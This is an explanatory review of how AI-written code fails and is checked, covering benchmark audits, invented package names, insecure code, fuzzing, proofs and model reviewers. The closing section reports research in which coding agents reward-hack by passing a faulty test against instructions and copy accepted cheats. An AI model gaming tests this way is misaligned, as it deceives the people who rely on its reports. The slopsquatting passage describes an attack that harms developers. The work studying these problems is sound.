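
Even in 2024, most of the faulty programs ran. The most common of the 12 bug types was misunderstanding the problem or getting the logic wrong. In one example, the task was to join the numbers in a tuple into a single number, so that (1, 2, 3) becomes 123. The model's function multiplied a running total by ten and added the next number. This gives 123 for the sample, but (1, 23) gives 33 instead of 123. On HumanEval+, just over half of the bugs of this type came from failing to handle unusual inputs.

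Current coding *agents*, which edit whole projects and can run their own code, fail in some of the same ways. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reports on 126 real software problems that one agent did not solve. In 115 cases its change did not fix the problem, and in six it broke something that had worked. (The other five left no usable record.)

Coding agents still produce code that crashes, however. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) attributes 26.2% of 263 failures to code that would not build or crashed when it ran. In another 21.7%, the agent did not connect the new code to the part of the program that people use. For instance, an agent could write a correct export function but never attach it to the "Export" button, a kind of mistake that is hardly possible in a ten-line exercise.

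*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) traced 127 of 188 failing changes to a false claim the agent had made while working, for example that a library had a certain feature. Only about one in 26 false claims led directly to a defect.

Researchers disagree about how hallucination relates to flawed code. Dou and colleagues use the word for one of their 12 types, code that has little to do with the request. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucination as a possible cause of several kinds of bug. That seems more useful, because a mistake about a library can make a program crash or quietly return the wrong answer. But few of the 126 studies in the survey identify hallucination as the cause of a bug, so the share of bugs it causes is still unknown.

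### Scoring by tests

A model's answer usually varies from one attempt to the next, so a single attempt at each problem gives a noisy score. The standard measure, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes every test. To estimate it for one problem, a researcher collects *n* attempts, counts the number *c* that pass, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

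where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no passing attempt. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and three pass. For *k* = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For *k* = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the result is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

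The formula uses only groups of five different attempts. A simpler calculation takes the 30% success rate and computes 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 0.83. This method gives results that are too low on average because it corresponds to drawing five times from the ten attempts and putting each one back, so the same failure can come up more than once.

Reporting more than one value of *k* helps to show how a model fails. A model with a pass@1 of 0.30 might solve three problems in ten every time and never solve the rest, in which case its pass@5 is also 0.30. Or it might solve every problem in about three attempts out of ten, which gives a pass@5 of roughly 0.9. But a high pass@5 is useful only to somebody who can tell which of the five programs is right. The benchmark uses hidden tests for this, and the user often has nothing comparable.

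### Tests for whole projects

Problems in HumanEval and similar benchmarks each require one short function. SWE-bench, from 2023, instead uses problems from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem began with a report from a user or developer and has a human-written solution and tests.

The tests come in two types. Suppose a project contains the function that ignores "odd", and a user reports that it returns 54 for 30, 13, 24, 321. A developer corrects the function and adds a test that this list should give 0. The new test fails on the old code and passes on the corrected code. The project also has an older test, called a *regression test*, that 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 12, and it passes both before and after the correction.

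The benchmark gives the model the user's report and the old code, but not the tests. It then runs all the tests on the model's version of the code, and the problem counts as solved only if every test passes. A function that always returned 0 would pass the new test here but fail the regression test.

Many of the original SWE-bench problems had vague descriptions or unfair tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three per problem, and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. For about 18 months, developers routinely quoted their scores on it when they released a model.

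### OpenAI's two audits

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found material faults in 59.4% of the problems.

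The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the 138 problems, was a test that required the solution to be written in a particular way. In one problem, a user asked for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, to show the types that programmers write next to their variables. The developers' solution added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The user's report never mentions that name, so a model can solve the problem but fail the tests because it chose another one.

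In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. For example, one change to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three problems in the same function. The description covered only one of them, but the tests checked for all three.

The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI picked, which were ones a model often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. If nobody could pass those 82 without luck or prior knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%, only slightly above the best score at the time.

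The problems and their solutions are public, and some models had evidently been trained on some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. One required a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for, but the model's reasoning included the detail that the parameter was added around version 4.1 of the software. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce another problem and its solution when given only the problem's identification number. Scores could therefore rise because a model had memorized more, even if it programmed no better.

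OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of problems from the company Scale AI. Scale AI's paper *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5 had the best score at the benchmark's launch, 23.3%. Eight months later, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public problems was 80.3%.

OpenAI then audited this set too, as it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious problems. AI agents investigated these by running tests and reading the projects' code, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 of the problems broken. Five engineers also reviewed each problem and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the whole benchmark is broken. It withdrew its recommendation on July 8, less than five months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new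 AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. A separate audit, in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, had found 15% to 24% of the problems unsolvable.

If 30% of the problems are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%. A score of 80.3% means the model also passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes may have been lucky guesses about what the tests required, but copying is another possible explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

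### Rejecting good code and accepting bad code

The `get_annotation` test causes false rejections because it fails code that does what the user asked. Other tests cause false acceptances by passing flawed code. A test of the odd-sum function would do this if it used only the list 5, 8, 7, 1. As with FActScore, the two kinds of mistake can partly cancel out in a benchmark's average.

The audits found more false rejections than false acceptances, partly because of which problems they examined. A test that accepts bad code makes a problem look easy, and the audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it would have missed most such tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers named tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of all problems, compared with 4.1% for the agents and the researcher. The true figure could well be higher, because few people investigate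 a program that has passed.

For a user, false acceptances are usually worse than false rejections. A developer whose good code fails a test will probably find out why, but bad code that passes may go straight into the product.

### What came next

No single benchmark has replaced these two. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis switched from SWE-Bench Pro to DeepSWE, which has 113 problems in five languages. Human experts vetted the problems, which come from private code that models are less likely to have seen. Because there are so few problems, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way.

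FrontierCode is designed to improve grading, and uses written criteria as well as tests. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote its problems, spending over 40 hours on each, and defined what they would accept into their own projects. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports a false-positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, though Cognition built the benchmark and so has an interest in the comparison. *SWE-Bench ProMax* covers large-scale refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does. The best model succeeds on 41.2% of its tasks.

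*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tests what happens when nobody checks an agent's code between requests. It uses 280 sequences of 20 consecutive changes from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent receives the 20 requests one at a time, each in a new conversation, and works on whatever code its earlier attempts left. Hidden tests run after every request, but the agent never learns the results.

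Ten recent models completed between 66% and 84% of the individual requests, but on average only 51% of attempts at a full sequence ended with every test passing. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 66.7%. The main problem was unnoticed mistakes, because a request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from sound code. Poor style mattered less, since the agents' correct code was almost as good to build on as the human developers' code. The agents were also poor at noticing mistakes. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time.

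This resembles how many people now use coding agents more closely than a set of unrelated problems does. But it depends on hidden tests that share some of the weaknesses of SWE-bench's tests. To reduce these weaknesses, Cuadron and Gupta had models from three families compare each description with its tests and rewrite the description until all three accepted the wording.

### Invented packages

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) measured how often models name packages that do not exist. Five models each answered about 40,000 programming questions, half about Python and half about JavaScript, giving 199,840 responses. Churilov extracted the package names and looked them up in npm and PyPI, the package registries for JavaScript and Python. A name counted as invented if no such package existed when the model answered.

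| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Responses with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the worst figure in the first column and the best in the second. It declined or gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions, and a response without code cannot contain an invented package.

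In an earlier study that used the same questions, the rate for models from 2023 and 2024 averaged 5.2% of mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new study, has therefore caught up with the commercial models. The best commercial models have hardly improved on GPT-4 Turbo, which had a rate of 3.59% in the earlier study.

In Python, the name a program imports can differ from the package's name. For example, `import yaml` is correct although the package is called PyYAML. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper wrongly counted many such imports as invented packages. Correcting this and some smaller errors lowered every model's measured rate by about a fifth.

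The models often invent the same package names. All five invented the same 104 names, which make up under 5% of the distinct invented names but 42% of all mentions of invented names. More than half of the 104 differ by a single character from the name of a real package.

Attackers can exploit this repetition by asking several models for code, collecting the package names they invent, and registering a harmful package under one of them. Anyone who later follows a model's advice to install that package will run the attacker's code. This attack is called *slopsquatting*. Checking that the package exists and installs does not detect the attack, because the attacker has registered a real package under that name.

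So far this seems to be rare. About six months later, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented package names. At least one of those packages contained malware, but others may have been harmless, since researchers sometimes register such names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had once hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

Churilov's list of names that all five models invent was public by mistake from April to November 2026, which provides some evidence on whether publishing such names leads more people to register them. People registered one of the 104 names on the corrected list and 24 of the 2,178 other names, or about 1% in each case. This is only mildly reassuring, because the study was too small to detect an increase from 1% to anything below about 10%.

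Attackers cannot register every package name that a model invents. Only the Ember project can register names that begin with `@ember/`, and PyPI blocks some names. The study covers models that answered without looking anything up. An agent that searches the registry first would probably invent fewer packages, but the search would not protect it from a name that an attacker has already registered.

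### Code that works but is insecure

Ordinary tests rarely reveal insecure code because they check the program's intended uses, while attackers use it in unintended ways. Security tests alone are also inadequate, because a program that does nothing would pass them. Two studies from October 2026 therefore tested the same code separately for function and security.

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, tested 32 models on CWEval, a set of 119 short tasks in five languages. Each task involves a known security risk, but its description does not mention security. They collected 100 attempts per task from each model and calculated pass@k twice, first counting all the attempts that worked and then only those that also withstood an attack.

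For instance, if six of ten attempts work and three of those are also secure, the scores for a single attempt are 0.60 and 0.30. The gap of 0.30 is the chance of getting code that works but is insecure. With five attempts, the scores are 1 and 0.92, so the gap shrinks to 0.08, but again this helps only a user who can tell which attempt is secure.

Among the newest flagship models, the single-attempt gap ranged from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In all seven model families, the newest flagship wrote secure, working code more often than the oldest. But nearly all the working programs that wrote to a log still allowed log injection, usually through a line similar to the one shown earlier. Some newer models were also worse in particular respects. For one task, code from earlier Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek flagships searched for the user's text literally, while code from the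 newest ones treated it as a pattern, which lets an attacker submit a pattern that takes a very long time to match.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used larger tasks. For each of 150 real vulnerabilities, the vulnerable code was removed from the project, whether it was a function, a whole file or a larger part of the program. An agent then had to write the missing code from a description of only what that code should do. The security tests carried out a known attack on the finished program.

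The six agents' code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but it both worked and was secure in only 16.4% to 25.1%. In one task, Kimi K3 wrote a service that imports files in YAML, a common text format for data. It ran 33 checks of its own, and the code passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But the code failed all four security tests because it used the YAML library's default settings, which let anyone uploading a file create objects of their choice inside the program. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe mode and passed all the tests.

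Every task in this benchmark comes from a place where real developers had made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured the harder cases, so the results don't mean that three quarters of all AI-written code is insecure. Results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol produced working but insecure code in 13% of its attempts on CWEval and in about 64% on this benchmark.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the test on four models, adding one sentence to the request that asked for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities.

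| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 87.6% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 70.4% | 19.1% |

For three of the four models, the reminder greatly increased the share of secure code with almost no loss of function. These models could evidently avoid many of the vulnerabilities but did not do so unless asked. It is therefore worth asking for secure code, although more than half of the tasks still ended in failure or insecure code.

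The reminder helped least on tasks where security depends on a decision that the description leaves open. Without the reminder, the six agents wrote working, secure code for 34.3% of tasks about memory errors, where the fix is often a routine check that an index is within a list's bounds. For tasks about revealing private information, the figure was 0.7%, and it stayed very low with the reminder. These tasks require an agent to know which data a program may show to whom. A careful human programmer given the same description might not know this either, but could ask.

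## Checking code by running, analysing and proving

Code that passes its tests can still be insecure, so programmers also use tools that look for faults in other ways. Each tool misses different kinds of faults, and a short example can show most of these gaps.

### One faulty function and seven tools

Suppose a website asks visitors to type a list of numbers, and its programmer asks a model for a function that adds up the odd elements in even positions. The model writes this:

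```python
import intelligentcache

def odd_sum(text: str) -> int:
    if text == "":
        return None
    numbers = eval(text)
    return sum(numbers[::2])
```

The Python interpreter stops at the first line because it cannot find a package called `intelligentcache`, and a lookup in the PyPI registry finds none either. According to *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a test of coding models that people run on their own computers, this is a name that the models really invented. About half of the 179 suggestions that the test's classifier flagged did not exist on PyPI. The other half did exist, but had suspicious details. One was `pil`, which is easily mistaken for the image library Pillow. A lookup that asks only whether a name exists would have passed all of these. (Some of the flags may have been mistakes, since `taskgraph`, another flagged name, belongs to Mozilla.)

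A package's registration date is another clue. Churilov used it to spot invented names that somebody had registered later. A developer can treat a very new package as a warning sign, since the model is unlikely to have learned about it in training.

The function never uses the package, so the programmer can delete the first line. The function still ignores the word "odd", and a unit test with the input "30, 13, 24, 321" reveals the error because the function returns 54 instead of 0.

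A type checker reads the code without running it and looks for values of the wrong kind. The function is declared to return a whole number (`int`), but for empty text it returns `None`, Python's marker for "no value", so the type checker reports the mismatch. It doesn't flag 54, because 54 is a whole number.

A static security analyser, such as Bandit or Semgrep, searches the code for risky patterns. It flags `eval`, which runs whatever the visitor typed as Python code, even a command that deletes files. The usual fix is `ast.literal_eval`, which accepts only plain values such as numbers and lists.

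A fuzzer runs the program on a great many generated inputs and reports any that make it crash or hang. It would soon try a single number, such as "5", which Python would read as a number instead of a list, and the function would crash. *SAFuzz* (2026) applies fuzzing to model-written code because unit tests are poor at finding timeouts and overflows, even when they run nearly every line.

A fuzzer alone does not detect wrong answers, but a programmer can give it a rule to check. For this function, adding an even number to the end of the list should never change the result. The function returns 12 for "5, 8, 7, 1" and 16 for "5, 8, 7, 1, 4", which reveals an error without anyone having to work out the right answer for either list.

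A proof checker needs an exact specification. Here, the specification is that for a list *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, the result equals the sum of every *a*ᵢ for which *i* is even and *a*ᵢ is odd. A person or a model then writes a proof that the code meets this specification for every possible list, and the checker examines each step. The function above has no such proof, because 30, 13, 24, 321 is a counterexample. But if the specification also left out "odd", the function could be proved to meet it.

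| Tool | What goes in | What comes back | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | The program and an input | A result or an error message | The program finished on that input |
| Registry lookup | A package name | Whether it exists, with its details | Somebody has registered the name |
| Unit tests | Inputs with their expected outputs | The expected and actual output for each failure | The outputs were right on the inputs tried |
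| Type checker | The code | Lines where the kinds of value do not match | The values fit the kinds declared in the code |
| Security analyser | The code and a set of rules | Lines that match a risky pattern | No rule matched |
| Fuzzer | The program and perhaps a rule | Inputs that cause a crash, a hang or a broken rule | None of the inputs tried caused a failure |
| Proof checker | The code, a specification and a proof | Acceptance, or the step that fails | The code meets the specification on every input it covers |

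### Does running the code help a model repair it?

In a repair loop, software runs the program and pastes the result into the model's next prompt. In *Dr. Boot* (2025), for example, the feedback contains the type of error or a note that the program timed out. If the program ran but gave a wrong answer, the feedback shows the expected and actual outputs. For `odd_sum`, "Expected 0, got 54" is a useful clue because 54 is the sum of 30 and 24, the two even numbers the function should have left out.

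Small models improve with this kind of feedback. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B solved 46.7% of the HumanEval exercises alone and 57.3% when it could revise its code after a run. As with other kinds of revision, a fair test would compare this result with letting the model try again from scratch.

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, made this comparison with three very small models. It covered 290 cases in which a model had already failed a problem eight times. The models then had four more attempts at each problem, with different information in the prompt.

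| Information in the prompt | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| The task only | 26 |
| The task and the failed program | 8 |
| The same, with generic advice | 11 |
| The task, the failed program and facts from running it | 26 |

Models did worse when they saw only the failed program, perhaps because they stayed too close to it. Adding information from running it offset this harm, but starting again worked equally well. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) also found that small models did better with fresh attempts than with repair.

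For stronger models, the best evidence is a controlled comparison by Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*. They gave three coding agents 200 problems from two SWE-bench collections. In one condition, the agents could run code freely. In another, the researchers told them not to run tests and did not install the packages the projects needed.

| Agent | Solved without running code | Solved with running code |
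|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | 127 of 200 | 131 of 200 |
| Codex (GPT-5.2) | 147 of 200 | 148 of 200 |
| OpenCode (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B) | 20 of 200 | 20 of 200 |

The two commercial agents' combined solve rate was 1.25 percentage points higher when they could run code, a difference that could easily be chance. They solved 21 problems only when they could run code and 16 only when they could not. Claude Code used less than half as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) when it could not run anything.

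The agents' behaviour helps explain this. Claude Code found the right file more than 95% of the time in either condition, and the commercial agents finished 54% to 66% of the problems with a single edit. In 81% to 100% of the cases where they failed, their code had passed the tests they chose to run, so running it gave them little reason to change it.

I would not conclude from this that agents can do without running code. SWE-bench problems are public, and OpenAI found signs that GPT-5.2 had memorised some of them. Memorisation would help most when an agent cannot experiment. Lin and colleagues found that only 24% of Claude Code's changes and 1% of Codex's were identical across the two conditions. This makes word-for-word recall unlikely, but an agent could still remember roughly where the fix belongs. They also point out that Qwen2.5-Coder's training ended before SWE-bench Verified came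 out, but this is weak evidence against memorisation because Verified is a selection of problems already public in 2023. Most of these problems also need only a short fix, and running code may matter more in longer work, where mistakes build up.

### When a model tests its own code

A model that left the "odd" condition out of `odd_sum` may well leave it out of the tests too, and then give 54 as the expected output for "30, 13, 24, 321".

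Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often this kind of shared mistake hides a fault. They collected faulty programs that five models had written for three sets of Python exercises, and kept only those that failed at most half of the official tests, so that the faults were not too obvious. Each model then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as the code or in a new one with only the task description. A fault counted as detected if some test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

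Tests written in a new conversation detected 25% of the faults, against about 14% for tests written after the code. All five models showed this difference. Giving a model both the description and the code was hardly better than giving it the code alone, which suggests that the models relied on the code to decide what the program should do. Asking them to reason step by step first did not solve the problem.

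Writing more tests did not help either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the description alone. It wrote 7,789 with one method that showed it the code and then asked it to check its own tests, but these detected fewer faults. Nearly all of the test sets ran more than 90% of the lines of code, and the tests often reached the faulty behaviour but expected the wrong result. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found the same tendency. When models wrote tests from faulty code, 3.84% of the tests confirmed the fault and 2.98% exposed it.

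It is therefore better to have a model write the tests from the description, in a new conversation and preferably before the code. Even then, the models in the first study missed three quarters of these faults. A new conversation will probably not fix a misunderstanding that comes from an ambiguous description, because the same model is likely to read the description the same way again.

A project's existing tests are independent of the model, but they mostly check that old features still work. An empty change can pass them because it breaks nothing, and *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) lists empty changes among the incorrect contributions that passed a project's tests.

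### Security alerts

Static analysers are quick and use few resources, so researchers often use them to grade the security of model-written code, but this is risky because they make many mistakes. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), reviewers examined 1,080 programs by GPT-4o, each written for a task that risked a particular security weakness. They found that weakness in 39% of the programs. The table shows the results of two widely used analysers per 100 programs.

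| Analyser | Flags among the 39 vulnerable programs | Flags among the 61 secure programs |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21 | 19 |
| CodeQL | 13 | 7 |

Semgrep missed nearly half of the vulnerable programs, but it rated 60% of the programs as secure, almost the same as the reviewers' 61%. A study that reported only these percentages would make Semgrep look very accurate.

An imperfect analyser can still provide useful feedback. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran Semgrep on a program after each new line. When Semgrep raised an alert, their software deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the alert and a suggested fix to the prompt, and let the model continue from there.

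On a set of tasks that tend to trigger alerts, the method with Semgrep raised the share of working, secure programs by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash from 52.5% to 64.4%. Having the model criticise and rewrite its own code without an analyser did nearly as well, at 63.5%. The analyser's main advantage here was that the model had to write much less. The method with Semgrep took 1.7 times as much output as a single attempt, compared with 18.3 times for rewriting without an analyser.

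The method cannot help when the analyser raises no alert. On a second set of tasks, Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure.

In a third set, the alert was wrong for the task. The models had to write web servers that accepted connections from other machines, which a Semgrep rule treats as risky. Despite an instruction to put the task first, the models followed the alert in 79 of 83 cases and removed the required setting. Neither the test software nor the simulated attacks could then reach these servers, so fewer attacks succeeded even though the code was no more secure.

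### Proofs that code is correct

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. A programmer using Dafny, a programming language designed for this, or Verus, a similar tool for Rust, adds hints to the code, and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof. In Lean, a person or model writes a proof in full detail, often using automation, and a small program called the kernel checks it.

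Writing such proofs used to take specialists a long time, but models have improved at it very quickly. In September 2025, *A benchmark for vericoding* reported success rates of 82.2% in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean for writing code together with a proof. In October 2026, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems for a collection of 1,007 Rust programs. The proofs took about 35 hours in total, at a median cost of $1.20 each.

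One of these programs reverses the digits of a whole number, so that 123 becomes 321, and returns 0 if the reversed number is too large to store. Software translated both the program and its specification into Lean and produced a theorem that the two agree for every allowed input. The main difficulty was the loop, which moves one digit at a time from the old number to the new one. For 123, it goes through these stages:

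| Digits left | Result so far |
|---|---|
| 123 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 0 | 321 |

The proof uses an *invariant*, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. Here, the invariant is that continuing from the current row gives the expected final answer. It holds at the start and each step preserves it, so the result is correct when the loop ends. Opus 5.5 found this invariant and completed the proof in about two minutes.

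In tests by the collection's creators, GPT-5.5 proved only 13.95% of the programs correct. But it had to use Verus and had a single attempt, while Opus 5.5 could run Lean any number of times and revise its proof. Such feedback seems to help a great deal. *Eureka* (2026) compares results on VERINA, a set of 189 verification tasks. Agents that revised their work using Lean's error messages proved at least 84.7%, while general-purpose models without this feedback proved between 10.6% and 19.6%, even with 128 attempts per task. The systems differed in other ways too, so feedback may not explain the whole gap.

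This is very different from the small effect that Lin and colleagues found for running code, probably because Lean checks the code against the full specification, whereas Lin's agents had to rely on tests they chose themselves.

Larger programs remain harder. *Vero* (2026) has 43 tasks that each involve several connected modules, and the best agent fully solved 27 of them.

### What a proof leaves open

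A proof can show that code meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what somebody wanted. In *P³* (2026), for instance, some agents wrote programs that met their specifications but were too slow for practical use, because the specifications included no speed requirement.

In a larger example, AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. A central theorem, shown in slides from Lean (2026), states that compressing any data and then decompressing it gives back the original. This guarantee is important, but on its own it would also hold for a "compressor" that left the data unchanged.

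The proofs also covered only part of the software. For kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a Claude agent fuzzed the library with over 105 million runs and found no memory faults in the verified code, which is impressive for this kind of software. But a small, malformed ZIP file could crash the program through the code that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had verified. The agent also found a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

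Serbanuta and colleagues started from specifications that experts had reviewed, but most programmers would have to write their own or ask a model to. GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification on the first attempt for 48.31% of the problems in the same collection. A type checker can find malformed specifications, but *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) points out that a well-formed one can still express the wrong thing. For example, a specification of `odd_sum` without the word "odd" would pass a type check.

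In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a task description and a C program, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a specification. An automatic verifier then tried to prove that the program met the specification. With GPT-5.5's specifications, the verifier accepted 126 of 500 correct programs (25.2%) and 33 of 903 incorrect ones (3.7%).

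Acceptance was therefore fairly good evidence that a program was correct, but the verifier failed to accept three quarters of the correct programs. Sometimes the specification was reasonable but the proof was too hard. In one case, the specification built up a shape step by step while the program used a formula for its size, and the verifier could not prove that the two agreed. An agent that could write and revise a full proof would probably do better, especially with the models' reasoning mode on, which Wang and colleagues had turned off.

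Of the 33 false acceptances, 27 happened because the specification matched the program's wrong behaviour instead of the description. Tests written after the code have the same problem. Wang and colleagues could confirm that the specification was faithful to the description for only about a quarter of the incorrect programs.

Tests can also help check specifications. Serbanuta and colleagues had to restate their specifications in another form, and they ran the new versions on example outputs to check that they accepted the right ones and rejected the wrong ones. They could check 658 of the 1,007 specifications this way, and an agent reviewed about 210 of the others.

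### Models as code reviewers

A reviewer model can read the request along with the code, so it may notice problems that nobody has written a rule or test for. Google added one to its coding agent, Jules, in 2025. In *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally*, Korevec, Hassen and Zhang (2025) write that the reviewer reads each finished change and flags problems, such as a required field that the new code silently drops. Jules then revises the change, and the process repeats until the reviewer finds no more problems. The article gives no error rate for the reviewer.

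Other evidence suggests that models miss many faults when they review code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that models were more likely to overrate code written by models than code written by people. In 37% of the mistaken approvals, the reviewing model had overlooked a fault, such as a missing check that the description explicitly asked for. The newer models in Cuadron and Gupta's study were also poor judges of finished code.

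Reviewers can be more useful when they look for a particular kind of fault. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), a model found three of four known security faults in website plugins, with a detection rate of up to 63%. The free version of Semgrep found none, though it might have found some with better rules.

Another possibility is to have a model write small checking programs, which give the same verdict every time and which people can read. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, start with a collection of model outputs labelled right or wrong. A model proposes several sets of Python checks. Another call to the model studies which bad outputs a set accepts and which good ones it rejects, and a third call edits the checks. The software repeats this 20 times, each time choosing the set with the highest value of

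F1 + *α*√(ln(1 + *T*)/(1 + *t*)) − *βm* + *γb*.

F1 measures how well the set's verdicts match the labels. The second term favours sets that the search has rarely tried to improve, where *T* is the total number of visits so far and *t* is the number of visits to this set. The third term penalises sets with many checks, where *m* is the number of checks. The last term rewards a set that judges more than half of the good outputs and more than half of the bad ones correctly; *b* is 1 for such a set and 0 otherwise. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tuned the weights *α*, *β* and *γ* for each task.

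The final sets contained between one and six checks. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then gave the best sets to GPT-4.1 as tools and asked it to try at least one on a draft before answering.

| Test | Accuracy without the checks | Accuracy with the checks |
|---|---|---|
| IFBench (following instructions) | 34.7% | 51.7% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.0% | 42.9% |
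| ComplexFuncBench (calling functions) | 61.7% | 63.3% |

The 17-point gain on IFBench makes sense, because a short program can directly check many instructions about form, which makes it clear what to change. The gain on programming was only 3.9 points. The rules for writing checks barred them from running other code, so they could inspect a program's text but not test it, which probably made them less useful there. The gains may also be smaller on new problems. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tried the checks on another model's answers, mostly with good results, but only on the same problems.

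### Passing the tests without doing the task

The tools above look for honest mistakes, but a model can also write code designed only to pass the tests, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how it spreads among coding agents. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade cheating, so an honest agent had to submit code that failed the test or report that the test was faulty.

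In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Wrongly accepting one agent's cheat can therefore lead its teammates to copy it.

Agents may still cheat after seeing a cheat that a reviewer has caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, far better than reviewers usually do with ordinary bugs. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the shared record, though it was nearly always labelled as rejected. They could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the test. This suggests that teams should remove such code from the record as well as labelling it.

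Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. But once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after seeing one. Which models do better may depend on the setting, since Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

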